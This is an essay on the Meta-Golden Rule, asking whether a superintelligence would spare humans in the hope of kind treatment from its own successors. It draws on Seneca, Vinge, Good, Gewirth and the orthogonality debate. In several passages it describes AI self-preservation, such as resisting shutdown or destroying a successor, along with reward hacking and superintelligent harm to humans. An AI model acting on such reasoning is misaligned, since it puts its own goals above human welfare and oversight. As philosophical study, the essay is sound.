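# The Golden Rule across levels of intelligence: would a superintelligence treat humans as it hopes its successors will treat it?

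## What is the rule, and where does it come from?

The Meta-Golden Rule is a moral rule for beings of unequal power: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The wording is Vernor Vinge's, from *The Singularity* (1993), where he paraphrased an idea he credited to the British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good. The rule is related to the Golden Rule, under which people treat others as they would like others to treat them, but someone who follows the Meta-Golden Rule treats those below them well and hopes for good treatment from a different group, those above them. "Inferior" and "superior" here refer to capability or power, not moral worth.

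People are now interested in the rule mainly because of AI. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every intellectual task, might have as much power over humans as humans have over animals. If a more capable system later surpassed it, it would be in the same position as humans. A few writers have suggested that a superintelligence that expects this might spare or help humans for that reason.

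### The chain

The suggestion assumes a chain of beings, each more powerful than the one before. Humans come first, then the first superintelligence, then its successor (a later, more capable AI system that may hold power over it), and so on. Each AI system has someone below it and, unless it is the last, someone above it. Humans are in the middle too if one extends the chain down to animals and today's AI systems, since humans have power over both.

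In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the usual reason for expecting more than one level of intelligence above humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. Vinge also expected the time between each new intelligence and the next to shrink.

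Some of their predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for the whole development, and by 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. The chain depends on the claim that each system will give way to a stronger one, but not on any of these dates.

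The main difficulty in this chain is that a superintelligence would help one party and depend on another for its reward. In ordinary cooperation, people help those who can help them back, which is direct reciprocity. But a superintelligence that spares humans may get nothing from them that it could not get for itself. Any reward it hopes for has to come from its successor, which received no favour from it. By then, humans are two links below the successor and cannot repay anyone.

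### A duty, a prediction and a bargain

People can mean different things when they endorse the rule. They may mean that a superintelligence has a duty to treat humans as it would want its successor to treat it. They may mean it as a prediction that a superintelligence will do so. Or they may see the rule as a bargain, in which a superintelligence that follows it ends up better off than one that breaks it.

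None of these claims implies the others. Cruelty to slaves was wrong in ancient Rome but common there, so a duty can hold even when the prediction that people will follow it is false. A superintelligence might treat humans well because its developers trained it to, which would make the prediction true even if nobody had a duty to follow the rule or gained anything by following it. A bargain could also be available to an agent that overlooks it, or whose goals are so strange that it places no value on good treatment from a successor.

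Arguments for the rule tend to shift between the three. One argument is that a superintelligence will be wise, that a wise being sees that the rule is right, and that humans are therefore safe. This moves from a duty to a prediction, and it needs a further reason why a being that sees what is right would also do it. Another argument starts from the fact that every AI system in the middle of the chain would be better off if all of them followed the rule, and concludes that each one has a selfish reason to follow it. That conclusion is wrong as it stands, as some simple arithmetic will show later.

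### Seneca on masters and slaves

In the 60s AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca stated the rule in a letter to his friend Lucilius about how masters should treat their slaves (Letter 47). He sums up his advice in a sentence that is nearly Vinge's: live with your inferior as you would want your superior to live with you.

Seneca argues for it in two ways. His moral argument is that slaves are human beings, born as their masters were, who breathe the same air and die the same death. His second argument appeals to prudence. When an imagined master objects that he has no master himself, Seneca replies that the master is young and may someday have one. He lists people who lost their freedom late in life or after holding high rank, among them Hecuba, the queen of Troy, and Croesus, the king of Lydia. He also tells the story of Callistus, whose master put him up for sale with the worthless slaves.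 Callistus became a powerful freedman at the imperial court, and Seneca says he saw the former master standing at Callistus's door, kept out while others were let in.

Croesus's case resembles that of a superintelligence with a successor, but Callistus's does not. Callistus punished the man who had wronged him. This is direct reciprocity after a reversal of rank, and it would apply to AI only if humans might someday rise above the superintelligence that had mistreated them. Croesus was captured by a conqueror who had never been his slave. His case shows that a powerful man can end up under someone more powerful, but not that the conqueror cared how Croesus had treated those beneath him, and Seneca doesn't claim that he did. So the prudential argument had a gap from the beginning. You may one day have a superior, but that doesn't mean your conduct now will affect how he treats you.

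### Vinge, Good and a missing source

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. He presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought people could not prevent this or safely confine the resulting intelligence. In his view, people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

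He raises Good's Meta-Golden Rule in a parenthesis, while asking how bad life after the Singularity could be. He suggests that extinction may not be the most frightening possibility, and tells the reader to think of the ways humans relate to animals. He pictures minds of roughly human ability serving as components of larger ones, some doing only signal processing. He calls the rule "a wonderful, paradoxical idea" and says that most of his friends don't believe it. The reason he gives is that "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate", which in the terms used above means that nobody has managed to spell out the bargain.

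Vinge adds that if humans were able to follow the rule, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. A human who is kind to weaker beings, with nothing to gain from them, learns that at least one kind of powerful creature behaves that way. Near the end of the essay, he returns to the rule as one of the "glimmerings" he sees of an ethics for the new era. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a trimmed version of the same essay, leaves the rule out in both places, so he seems not to have thought it indispensable.

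The rule's attribution to Good is uncertain. In his notes, Vinge asks readers for help because he cannot find where Good stated it, though he clearly remembers "hearing about it sometime in the 1960s". Good's writings from around that time come close to the subject but don't settle whether he stated the rule.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes most of the chain of machines designing their successors, but not the Golden Rule. In it, people teach a machine how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

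Most of Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines, which seems the natural place to look for the rule, presents a theory of how brains and machines might represent meaning. It has sections on information retrieval, assemblies of brain cells and the "economy of meaning", and none of its headings mentions ethics. Vinge quotes the paper at length and lists it in his notes, beside the entry where he says that he cannot find the rule. This suggests that the paper is not the source, but doesn't prove it.

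Another candidate is "The Human Preserve", which Good wrote for a 1964 symposium on extraterrestrial life and published in the magazine *Spaceflight* in September 1965. He reworked the theme in several later articles. In the last of these, *The Chief Entities*, Good (1980) imagined that very advanced beings, possibly machines, already govern the galaxy and keep humans in something like a zoo. He wrote that humans shouldn't complain, since a preserve is better than a jungle. The same article describes a much less friendly scene in which humans hold the power. If explorers found robots on the far side of the moon and thought them a danger to colonization, Good says, humans would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few in captivity for research.

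Together, these two scenes almost illustrate the Meta-Golden Rule, since humans hope for a gentle zoo from those above them while planning a harsh one for those below them. Good doesn't draw this moral, at least not in the 1980 version. He does predict that, until humans reach "cosmic maturity", fear of retaliation will probably decide galactic politics more than ethics will, which counts against the rule.

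The rule also does not appear in Good's chapter "Ethical Machines" (1982), where one might expect it because he argues that a machine could work out ethics for itself. The rule therefore has no established source in Good's work. Vinge may have remembered something Good said in a talk or conversation, or he may have misremembered who stated the rule.

### Haley's metalaw

Vinge notes that readers had pointed him to Andrew Haley and G. Harry Stine, who had both written about "metalaw" for dealings with extraterrestrials. Haley, an American lawyer and one of the founders of space law, introduced the term in the 1950s. He worried that the Golden Rule would fail between species, since someone who treats an alien as he would like to be treated might put it in a warm room full of oxygen and kill it. Haley proposed instead that we do unto others as they would have us do unto them.

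Haley's correction and the Meta-Golden Rule address different faults. Haley changed whose wishes count, from the actor's to the recipient's, and his version works the same way between equals and unequals. The Meta-Golden Rule keeps the actor's wishes as the standard but changes the parties, so that the actor treats those below it as it would want those above it to treat it. A superintelligence could follow this rule faithfully and still harm humans if what it would want from a superior differs greatly from what humans want from it. It would then need Haley's correction as well.

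### Van Belle's "recurprocity"

Van Belle (2026), of the University of Cape Town, gives the fullest recent statement of the idea in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. He asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge humans, whereas most authors in AI ethics ask how humans should treat AI systems. He opens by imagining what aliens due to reach Earth in 2040 would think of us if they had intercepted every human broadcast. He then assumes that sentient superintelligence is reasonably probable, and that it would hold moral beliefs and act on them, but he doesn't assume that greater intelligence brings better morals.

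Van Belle found almost nothing in the literature on his question, and he proposes eight principles that such a being might hold. He calls the one discussed here "recurprocity", a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity", and also "strategic magnanimity". The principle is that a being can expect, or hope, that a superior species will treat it roughly as the being treats inferior ones. A superintelligence that treats humans well may therefore expect or hope for similar treatment from its own successor. Van Belle regards this as a special case of the Golden Rule, and adds that a superintelligence should also consider the generations after its immediate successor.

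He attaches a level of confidence to each of the eight.

| Principle | Content | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | A being can expect or hope for roughly the treatment from superiors that it gives to inferiors | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings have stronger moral qualities, such as compassion and fairness | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions, for example between one human and humanity as a whole | High |
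| Increasing variance | Superintelligences differ from one another in morality more than humans do, for better and for worse | High |
| Insurance | Advanced beings preserve older species in case those species have qualities that nothing could replace | High |
| Precaution | Advanced beings protect creatures whose sentience is lower or unknown | High |
| Bloodline | Advanced beings favour their offspring, parents or family | Low |
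| Gradualism | Advanced beings give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than their own kind | High |

Van Belle writes that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the confidence levels are "subjective and tentative", meant mostly to invite discussion. A "high" in the table is therefore one scholar's hunch, and it isn't clear what the hunch is about. He might be confident that a superintelligence would see the point of recurprocity, that it would hold the principle sincerely, or that it would act on it even when doing so required sacrifice. His definition is similarly unclear about whether recurprocity is a bargain, a duty or a prediction. The word "expect" suits a bargain but "hope" does not, the link to the Golden Rule suggests a duty, and a confidence rating makes sense only for a prediction.

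The last row of the table matters most for humans. Van Belle is as confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above theirs as he is in recurprocity. The two ideas are compatible. People who love their dogs still spend more on their children, and a superintelligence could leave humans a comfortable corner of the solar system while keeping the rest. But when its needs conflict with those of humans, recurprocity and gradualism imply opposite choices, and Van Belle doesn't say which it would follow. His principle of increasing variance adds more uncertainty, since he expects some superintelligences to be altruists and others pure egoists.

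He concludes from this that humans should try to make a better impression. He suggests training AI systems more with rewards than with penalties, removing hateful and violent material from their data, and powering them with green energy. He also grades humanity's contributions to the arrival of superintelligence, giving top marks for financial investment and poor marks for the quality of the data and the purposes of the systems. He speculates that a superintelligence might value humans for their bodily and emotional experience, which it may be unable to reproduce.

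Some of this may be good advice, but recurprocity doesn't support it. A superintelligence that spares humans because it hopes its successor will treat it the same way has that motive whether humans were admirable or dreadful. The scorecard belongs to a different idea, that a superintelligence would reward merit or past service. That idea is hard to reconcile with Van Belle's view that humans probably cannot claim any moral privilege for having designed it.

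### When would the bargain pay?

Vinge's complaint about the missing payoff can be made exact with three quantities. Let *b* be what a superintelligence gains if its successor treats it well, and *c* what it costs the superintelligence to treat humans well. Let *D* be how much likelier good treatment from the successor is if the superintelligence treats humans well than if it doesn't. *D* is thus a difference between two probabilities. Following the rule pays when

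*D* × *b* > *c*.

Take *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, in whatever units the superintelligence cares about. Then *D* must exceed *c*/*b* = 0.4. Suppose its chance of good treatment is 30 per cent if it mistreats humans and 80 per cent if it treats them well. *D* is 0.5, the expected gain is 2.5, and subtracting *c* leaves a net gain of 0.5. If successors are generally kind, the chances might instead be 70 and 90 per cent. *D* is then 0.2, the expected gain is 1, and the superintelligence loses 1 by following the rule. Kinder successors are good for the superintelligence, but they weaken its selfish reason to spare humans, because it would probably be treated well even if it mistreated them.

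We can use the same numbers to see what is wrong with the argument that everyone gains if everyone complies. If every AI system in the chain follows the rule, each one in the middle loses 2 and receives 5, for a net gain of 3. If none does, each gets 0, so they would all prefer that everyone comply. But if a superintelligence's successor has already settled how it will behave, and won't be swayed by what happened to some humans long before, then *D* is zero for that superintelligence. Sparing humans leaves it 2 worse off whether the successor is kind or cruel, so it does better by not sparing them, and every other system in the same position can reason likewise. The last system in the chain also loses by being kind, and it has no successor that could be kind in return.

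The test is easier to pass when *c* is small relative to *b*. A being with the resources of a solar system might give up very little by leaving humans alone. If *c* were 0.05 instead of 2, a *D* of just over 0.01 would be enough. But if *D* is exactly zero, as it would be, for example, for a superintelligence certain that no successor will ever have power over it, the bargain fails for any *c* above zero.

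The Meta-Golden Rule could therefore protect humans in two ways. First, *D* might be large enough, perhaps because successors reward and punish, or because they reason so much like the superintelligence that its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. Second, a superintelligence might follow the rule even though *D* is small, because it believes the rule is right.

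## Does the Golden Rule reach down to weaker beings, and would a superintelligence heed it?

A superintelligence that spared humans out of moral conviction would have to believe that it owed them decent treatment and act on that belief. The Golden Rule is the obvious source for such a belief, since most of the world's religions and ethical traditions teach it in some form. But people mostly apply it among rough equals, such as neighbours or traders. Whether it also covers beings far weaker than whoever is applying it depends on how one interprets it.

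### The literal reading and role reversal

Read literally, the Golden Rule has you treat another party the way you want that party to treat you. This works tolerably well when both sides have similar needs, but badly when they don't. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, asks what it would mean for a grandmother to treat a child as she would have the child treat her. She may want the child to fetch her glasses and let her nap, which is a poor guide to raising a child. A superintelligence would get even less guidance from the literal reading. It might want humans to maintain its power supply, or want nothing from them, and it couldn't infer from either whether it may clear a city to build a data centre.

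The American philosopher Harry Gensler replaced the literal reading with a test of role reversal. *Understanding the Golden Rule* gives his version as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." It also cites President Kennedy's 1963 speech, made when the first black students were enrolling at the University of Alabama. Kennedy asked white Americans to imagine what second-class citizenship would be like for them if their skin were a different colour.

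Gensler's rule forbids doing something to another person while being unwilling for anyone to do the same to you in the same situation. In *Gensler's Golden Rule*, a post on a philosophy forum, jorndoe (2022) lists the four steps Gensler recommends: knowing how your action would affect others, imagining yourself on the receiving end, testing whether you are willing for that to happen, and acting accordingly.

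Suppose a superintelligence is considering whether to cover a region's farmland with solar panels, knowing that the people who live there would starve. It imagines itself in a position like theirs, dependent on a resource that it can't replace and that a much stronger being wants for something else. Then it considers whether it is willing for the stronger being to take the resource in that case. If it isn't, taking the farmland would break Gensler's rule.

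These steps only require the superintelligence to consider what it would accept in the humans' place, which it can do even if it is certain that it will never be there. None of them involves a successor, so if the role-reversal reading is right, the last system in the chain has the same duty to those below it as every other system.

### What a real superior adds

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave an example in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that comes very close to the Meta-Golden Rule. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B is tempted to imprison A. Hare held that someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the same act for anyone in the same position. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison him. B can't accept that, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison A.

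B is in the middle of a chain, as a superintelligence would be. But Hare noted that his argument would still work if C, B's creditor, didn't exist. Even if B owed nothing, he would have to decide what he was prepared to prescribe for a case in which he was the debtor. Having a real creditor only makes that case harder for B to ignore.

The successor has C's role in the Meta-Golden Rule. On the role-reversal reading, the Golden Rule already gives a superintelligence a duty to humans, and the Meta-Golden Rule adds a superior who may actually put it in the humans' position. This gives the superintelligence a selfish reason to take the reversal seriously, but it doesn't make its treatment by the successor depend on how it treats humans, just as C may imprison B however B treats A. Hare adapted his story from a parable in the Gospel of Matthew in which treatment from above does depend on treatment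 of those below. A king forgives a servant's enormous debt, hears that the servant has jailed a colleague over a small one, and withdraws his mercy. In the parable, *D*, the difference that good treatment of inferiors makes to treatment from above, is large because the king finds out and cares.

The astronomer Carl Sagan described the opposite of the Meta-Golden Rule in *Billions and Billions* (1997). People who follow his Tin Rule flatter their superiors and bully their inferiors. They apply the Golden Rule to those above them and the Iron Rule to those below, which is to do as you like to others before they do it to you.

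A superintelligence that followed the Tin Rule could want its successor's goodwill as much as one that followed the Meta-Golden Rule, but it would try to earn that goodwill by making itself useful. If successors care more about service than about what happened to humans, the Tin Rule works better. Prudence alone therefore doesn't rule it out, but role reversal does for most agents, because an agent that follows the Tin Rule would be the victim if its superior followed it too, and few agents would consent to that.

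What humans could claim under the Golden Rule also depends on whether it is a ban on harm or a demand for help. Anderson (2009), in *The Golden Rule*, points out that you can obey the negative form ("do not do to others...") by ignoring your neighbour. A superintelligence that left for another star and ignored humans from then on would comply. The positive form would oblige it to relieve human suffering and, as Anderson reads it, to bring humans up to the standard of well-being it would want for itself. Gensler's test is closer to the positive form, since leaving someone to starve when you could easily help is also a way of treating them.

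### When wants differ

A superintelligence might want very different things from humans. Suppose it is content for its successor to stop running it and keep a complete copy in storage, which it regards much as people regard a night's sleep. If it treated humans as it would want its successor to treat it, it might scan their brains, store the scans and use the planet for something else. It would be fully following the Meta-Golden Rule, even though no living humans would be left.

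Gensler's reply relies on the words "in the same situation". In an essay reprinted on the website GCGI, he explains that you must imagine yourself in the other person's exact place, with that person's likes. The superintelligence should therefore consider what it would accept if it were a creature with a body, a family and a fear of being archived. This form of role reversal already includes most of Haley's correction, which was to go by the recipient's wishes.

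The reply depends on how well one can imagine being someone else. Cox discusses nineteenth-century missionaries who ignored the values of the people they meant to help. Cox thinks their mistake is typical, not just a misapplication of the rule, and that anyone with real experience of others has often been wrong about what they want. Flores goes further in *The Not So Golden Rule*, arguing that nobody can follow the Golden Rule even in principle. He thinks Gensler's version shares a difficulty with the literal one because both rely on imagination.

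Cox's remedy, the "Rainbow Rule", is the same as Haley's, but he adds that the best way to learn what others want is to ask them. Humans, unlike animals, could answer in words if a superintelligence asked. But a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to get whatever answer it wanted. Asking also doesn't settle what to do when both sides want the same land.

Even a superintelligence that knew exactly what humans want could pass Gensler's test while acting against those wants. The test depends on whether the agent is willing *now* for someone to treat it the same way if it were in the other's place. If it depended instead on what the agent would want in that place, no judge could pass it when sentencing a prisoner, because in the prisoner's place she would want to go free. But she may be willing now for a court to jail her if she ever commits such a crime. Parents have a screaming toddler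 vaccinated on similar grounds, and a superintelligence could reason as they do. It might recognise that humans dread the archive, regard their dread as a confusion, and still pass the test because it is sincerely willing for someone to archive it too if it were ever so confused.

Hare faced the same problem with what he called the fanatic. His example was a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare admitted that his argument couldn't persuade such a person, but thought there were few of them. That is plausible among humans, because nearly everyone cares about their own survival. An AI whose only goal was to fill the universe with paperclips, the stock example in this field, would be a fanatic by design. It could be willing to be turned into paperclips itself if it were a human.

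### Do the powerless have any claims?

Some philosophers doubt that the powerful owe the powerless anything as a matter of justice. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He wrote that "the laws of humanity" would bind humans to treat these creatures gently, but that humans would owe them no justice and the creatures could have no rights or property. Hume thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need restraint from one another, and humans would not need restraint from creatures too weak to threaten or resist them.

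Next to a superintelligence, humans would be much like Hume's creatures. They might still hope for gentle treatment, but Hume thought this gentleness came from human sympathy, which a machine might not have.

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, developed a stricter view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that morality consists of the constraints that self-interested, rational agents would accept because each gains when the others accept them too. Those with nothing to offer fall outside this morality, and Gauthier accepted that this includes animals and people born with severe disabilities. On his view, a superintelligence would have moral reasons to restrain itself towards humans only while they had something to trade, such as labour or control of its electricity.

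The objection applies at every level of intelligence. If a successor gains nothing from a superintelligence, it owes the superintelligence no more than the superintelligence owes humans. Agents of equal power could agree to protect a weaker party, as people pass laws against cruelty to pets, but only if some of them already cared about that party.

Many philosophers take Gauthier's exclusions as a reason to reject his theory. A newborn can't bargain either, and few people think its claims begin when it becomes useful. Hume's own discussion also gives reason to think that the powerful may be poor judges of who has no claim on them. He observed that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted them to see the Indians as like his imaginary creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

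These replies draw on moral intuitions that a superintelligence might not share. Another reply replaces Gauthier's bargain with a fairer one. Anderson sees the Golden Rule in the American philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. If the parties didn't know whether they would be humans or superintelligences, they would have good reason to protect humans. But a superintelligence knows which it is, and would need a reason to set that knowledge aside. If the reason is that doing so is fair, the argument works only on agents that already care about fairness.

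### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show, without appealing to sympathy or fairness, that anyone who acts at all must, to be consistent, respect the rights of others. Kornai (2014) summarises the argument in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, in roughly the following steps.

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, by my own standards.
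3. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other such agent.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency, and Kornai describes it as a variant of the Golden Rule. No step of the argument depends on strength. If the argument works, a superintelligence that destroyed humans would contradict itself, however little it had to gain from them or fear from a successor. Like Gauthier, Gewirth starts from an agent that cares only about its own purposes.

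The weakest step is the fifth. A boxer needs to stay conscious to win and will do all he can to manage it, but he needn't think his opponent violates his rights by trying to knock him out. Similarly, a superintelligence could guard its power supply fiercely without claiming a *right* to it. By the sixth step, it would then have to admit that humans need freedom and well-being too, but it could admit this and still take them away. Gewirth's defenders answer that an agent can't regard interference with the conditions of its agency as permissible. A critic can reply that an agent may oppose interference without judging whether it is permissible.

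Kornai quotes two philosophers who were unconvinced by the argument. Kai Nielsen was sure that it "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find where. E. J. Bond objected that the argument turned wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai welcomes this consequence, because if wickedness is incompetence, more competent machines should be less wicked.

Kornai proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that would bind any AI able to reason and act on purpose. His model is the proof that no machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass. He sets a safety limit of one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations, and argues that the guarantee has to be mathematical because no physical safeguard could come near that precision.

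Formalising Gewirth's full argument would be a lot of work. Kornai reports that 15 people, many of them part-time, took six years to produce a computer-checked version of a 255-page proof in group theory, and Gewirth's argument takes 380 pages of ordinary prose. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows. This kind of check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. A critic who rejects the move from needs to rights can still reject whichever premise now contains it.

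A machine can't square the circle, but it could easily violate Gewirth's principle, and would only be inconsistent. Kornai acknowledges that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild", and that people who say "I know I shouldn't, but" over a slice of cheesecake live with it all the time. He hopes for a second theorem, showing that no system of reasoning can prove more than another without also proving Gewirth's principle, so that AI systems that rejected it would lose out to those that accepted it. He offers no proof and calls these remarks speculative. He also worries that an AI might accept the principle but fail to recognise humans as agents.

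### Would a sound argument change what it does?

Even if Gewirth or Gensler is right and a superintelligence can easily follow the argument, it might not live by the conclusion. Good's "Ethical Machines" (1982) was more optimistic. It suggested that an ultraintelligent machine could generalise from existing writing to one or more consistent ethical systems and work out what they imply, and gave this as a reason not to fear such a machine. But a machine that had worked out several systems would also need some reason to choose among them.

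Others have argued that intelligence and morality develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, a highly intelligent system would normally be moral too. Dung, summarizing his own work on the subject, reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence about machines, since the scientists were all humans with human upbringings. There were also exceptions, including Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates in physics who were ardent Nazis.

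Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument, which doesn't rely on moral beliefs producing motives. He begins with the difficulty of specifying a machine's goal. Programmers who want a machine to maximise paperclips would have to say whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left to clip. They can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine must *learn* any goal that is even slightly complex. It would do so by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants.

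To plan coherently, a machine must be able to count on its future selves to carry out its plans. Software has no clear line between a future self, a copy and a descendant, so Petersen thinks the machine would see all of them as pursuing one continuing project. He extends this reasoning back to the machine's designers. They started the project, so their intentions help determine its goal, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are not sharply separate from those of other humans either, so the machine ends up looking for a goal that fits everyone's goals together as well as possible. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

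The backward step is the hardest to accept. A grown woman may know what her parents hoped for, see how their hopes shaped her, and still want something else. Likewise, the designers' intentions would guide the machine only if it already wanted to do what they meant. And since it would be respecting humans as its makers rather than as weaker beings, it is less clear why it would also respect creatures that had no part in making it.

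Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He admits that the argument wouldn't apply if programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal. He also doesn't think coherence alone is enough to make an agent ethical, since, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard observed, one can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

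The main argument on the other side is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses the distinction between intelligence and final goals to argue against the claim that intelligence and morality develop together. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher who ever lived without caring about the answers. If all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to adopt a better goal, because that would normally mean fewer paperclips.

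Humans seem to revise their deepest goals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would too. Dung has two answers. Humans may have some final goals that they never revise, such as the drives to breathe and eat. Or humans and AI systems may differ, so that reasoning can change final goals in humans but not in AI systems.

Dung then considers three claims, taken from the mathematician Olle Häggström, that together appear to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally: there are objective moral truths; a superintelligence could know them; and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim moral internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per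 cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured its denial.

Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are rational or psychologically normal, or allow that other motives can override it. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant sense, or its desire for paperclips might override its moral motives. Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism doesn't help. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers on duty and feel no pull towards doing it. But they deny that the professor *sincerely judges* anything to be a duty, because they think a real moral judgement always motivates. If a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it hadn't really made a moral judgement.

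Dung also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to get high scores. The same methods can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung treats the reward function as setting the system's final goal. This is open to dispute, since a system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training. That would make its goals harder for developers to choose, but wouldn't make them moral. Dung leaves open whether a system could also learn the much wider abilities of a superintelligence under almost any reward.

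The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as a claim about what is likely. Dung's argument shows at most that a superintelligence could understand morality and ignore it. How often that would happen depends on how developers build such systems. If they successfully trained one to care about fairness, it would have a motive to listen to Gensler's argument, whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true.

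Both sides can agree that a superintelligence would reason well about ethics. Those who expect a sound moral argument to move it must make one of two assumptions. The first is that intelligence is enough to produce moral belief, and that such belief gives the agent a motive strong enough to outweigh its other motives. The second, which Petersen holds, is that reasoning can still change an agent's final goals. Those who think a superintelligence might remain unmoved must assume that beliefs lead to action only through something the agent already wants, as Hume did, and that a superintelligence might want nothing that morality could appeal to.

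Even an agent of that kind could have a selfish reason to follow the Meta-Golden Rule. A machine that wanted only paperclips would probably make fewer of them if a successor shut it down. So if it expected a successor it couldn't control, it would have a stake in how successors treat weaker beings.

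## Would a superintelligence expect successors it cannot control?

A superintelligence has a selfish reason to follow the Meta-Golden Rule only if it expects a more powerful successor, cannot fix that successor's goals, and cares what becomes of itself or its own goals. If it expects no successor, or can fix the successor's goals, nothing it does to humans will change how a successor treats it, and *D* is zero. If it doesn't care what becomes of itself or its goals, *b* is zero.

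### Would it build a successor?

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design better ones, and people who agree with him usually argue that greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this argument to conclude that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will.

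Anyone who builds something more capable than themselves has to make sure it shares their goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would face this problem just as humans do, and might therefore decline to build a successor. (When he writes of an AI's fears and wants, he means only that it acts as if it had them.) In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger system to collect the world's steel. The new system starts taking apart its maker's hardware, and destroys the maker when the maker resists. Copying the paperclip goal into the new system might not help. If each system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the first has built a stronger competitor for the same metal.

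The first AI could try to avoid this by giving its successor the same reward function. Salib thinks this could also fail, because an AI often learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. He describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the system learned to collect every key. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might find that casting works better and come to care about casting. The successor would do better on the reward function, but an AI that cares about bending would see it as a disaster.

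Whether an AI would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. Salib thinks they will come in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI is risky, few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

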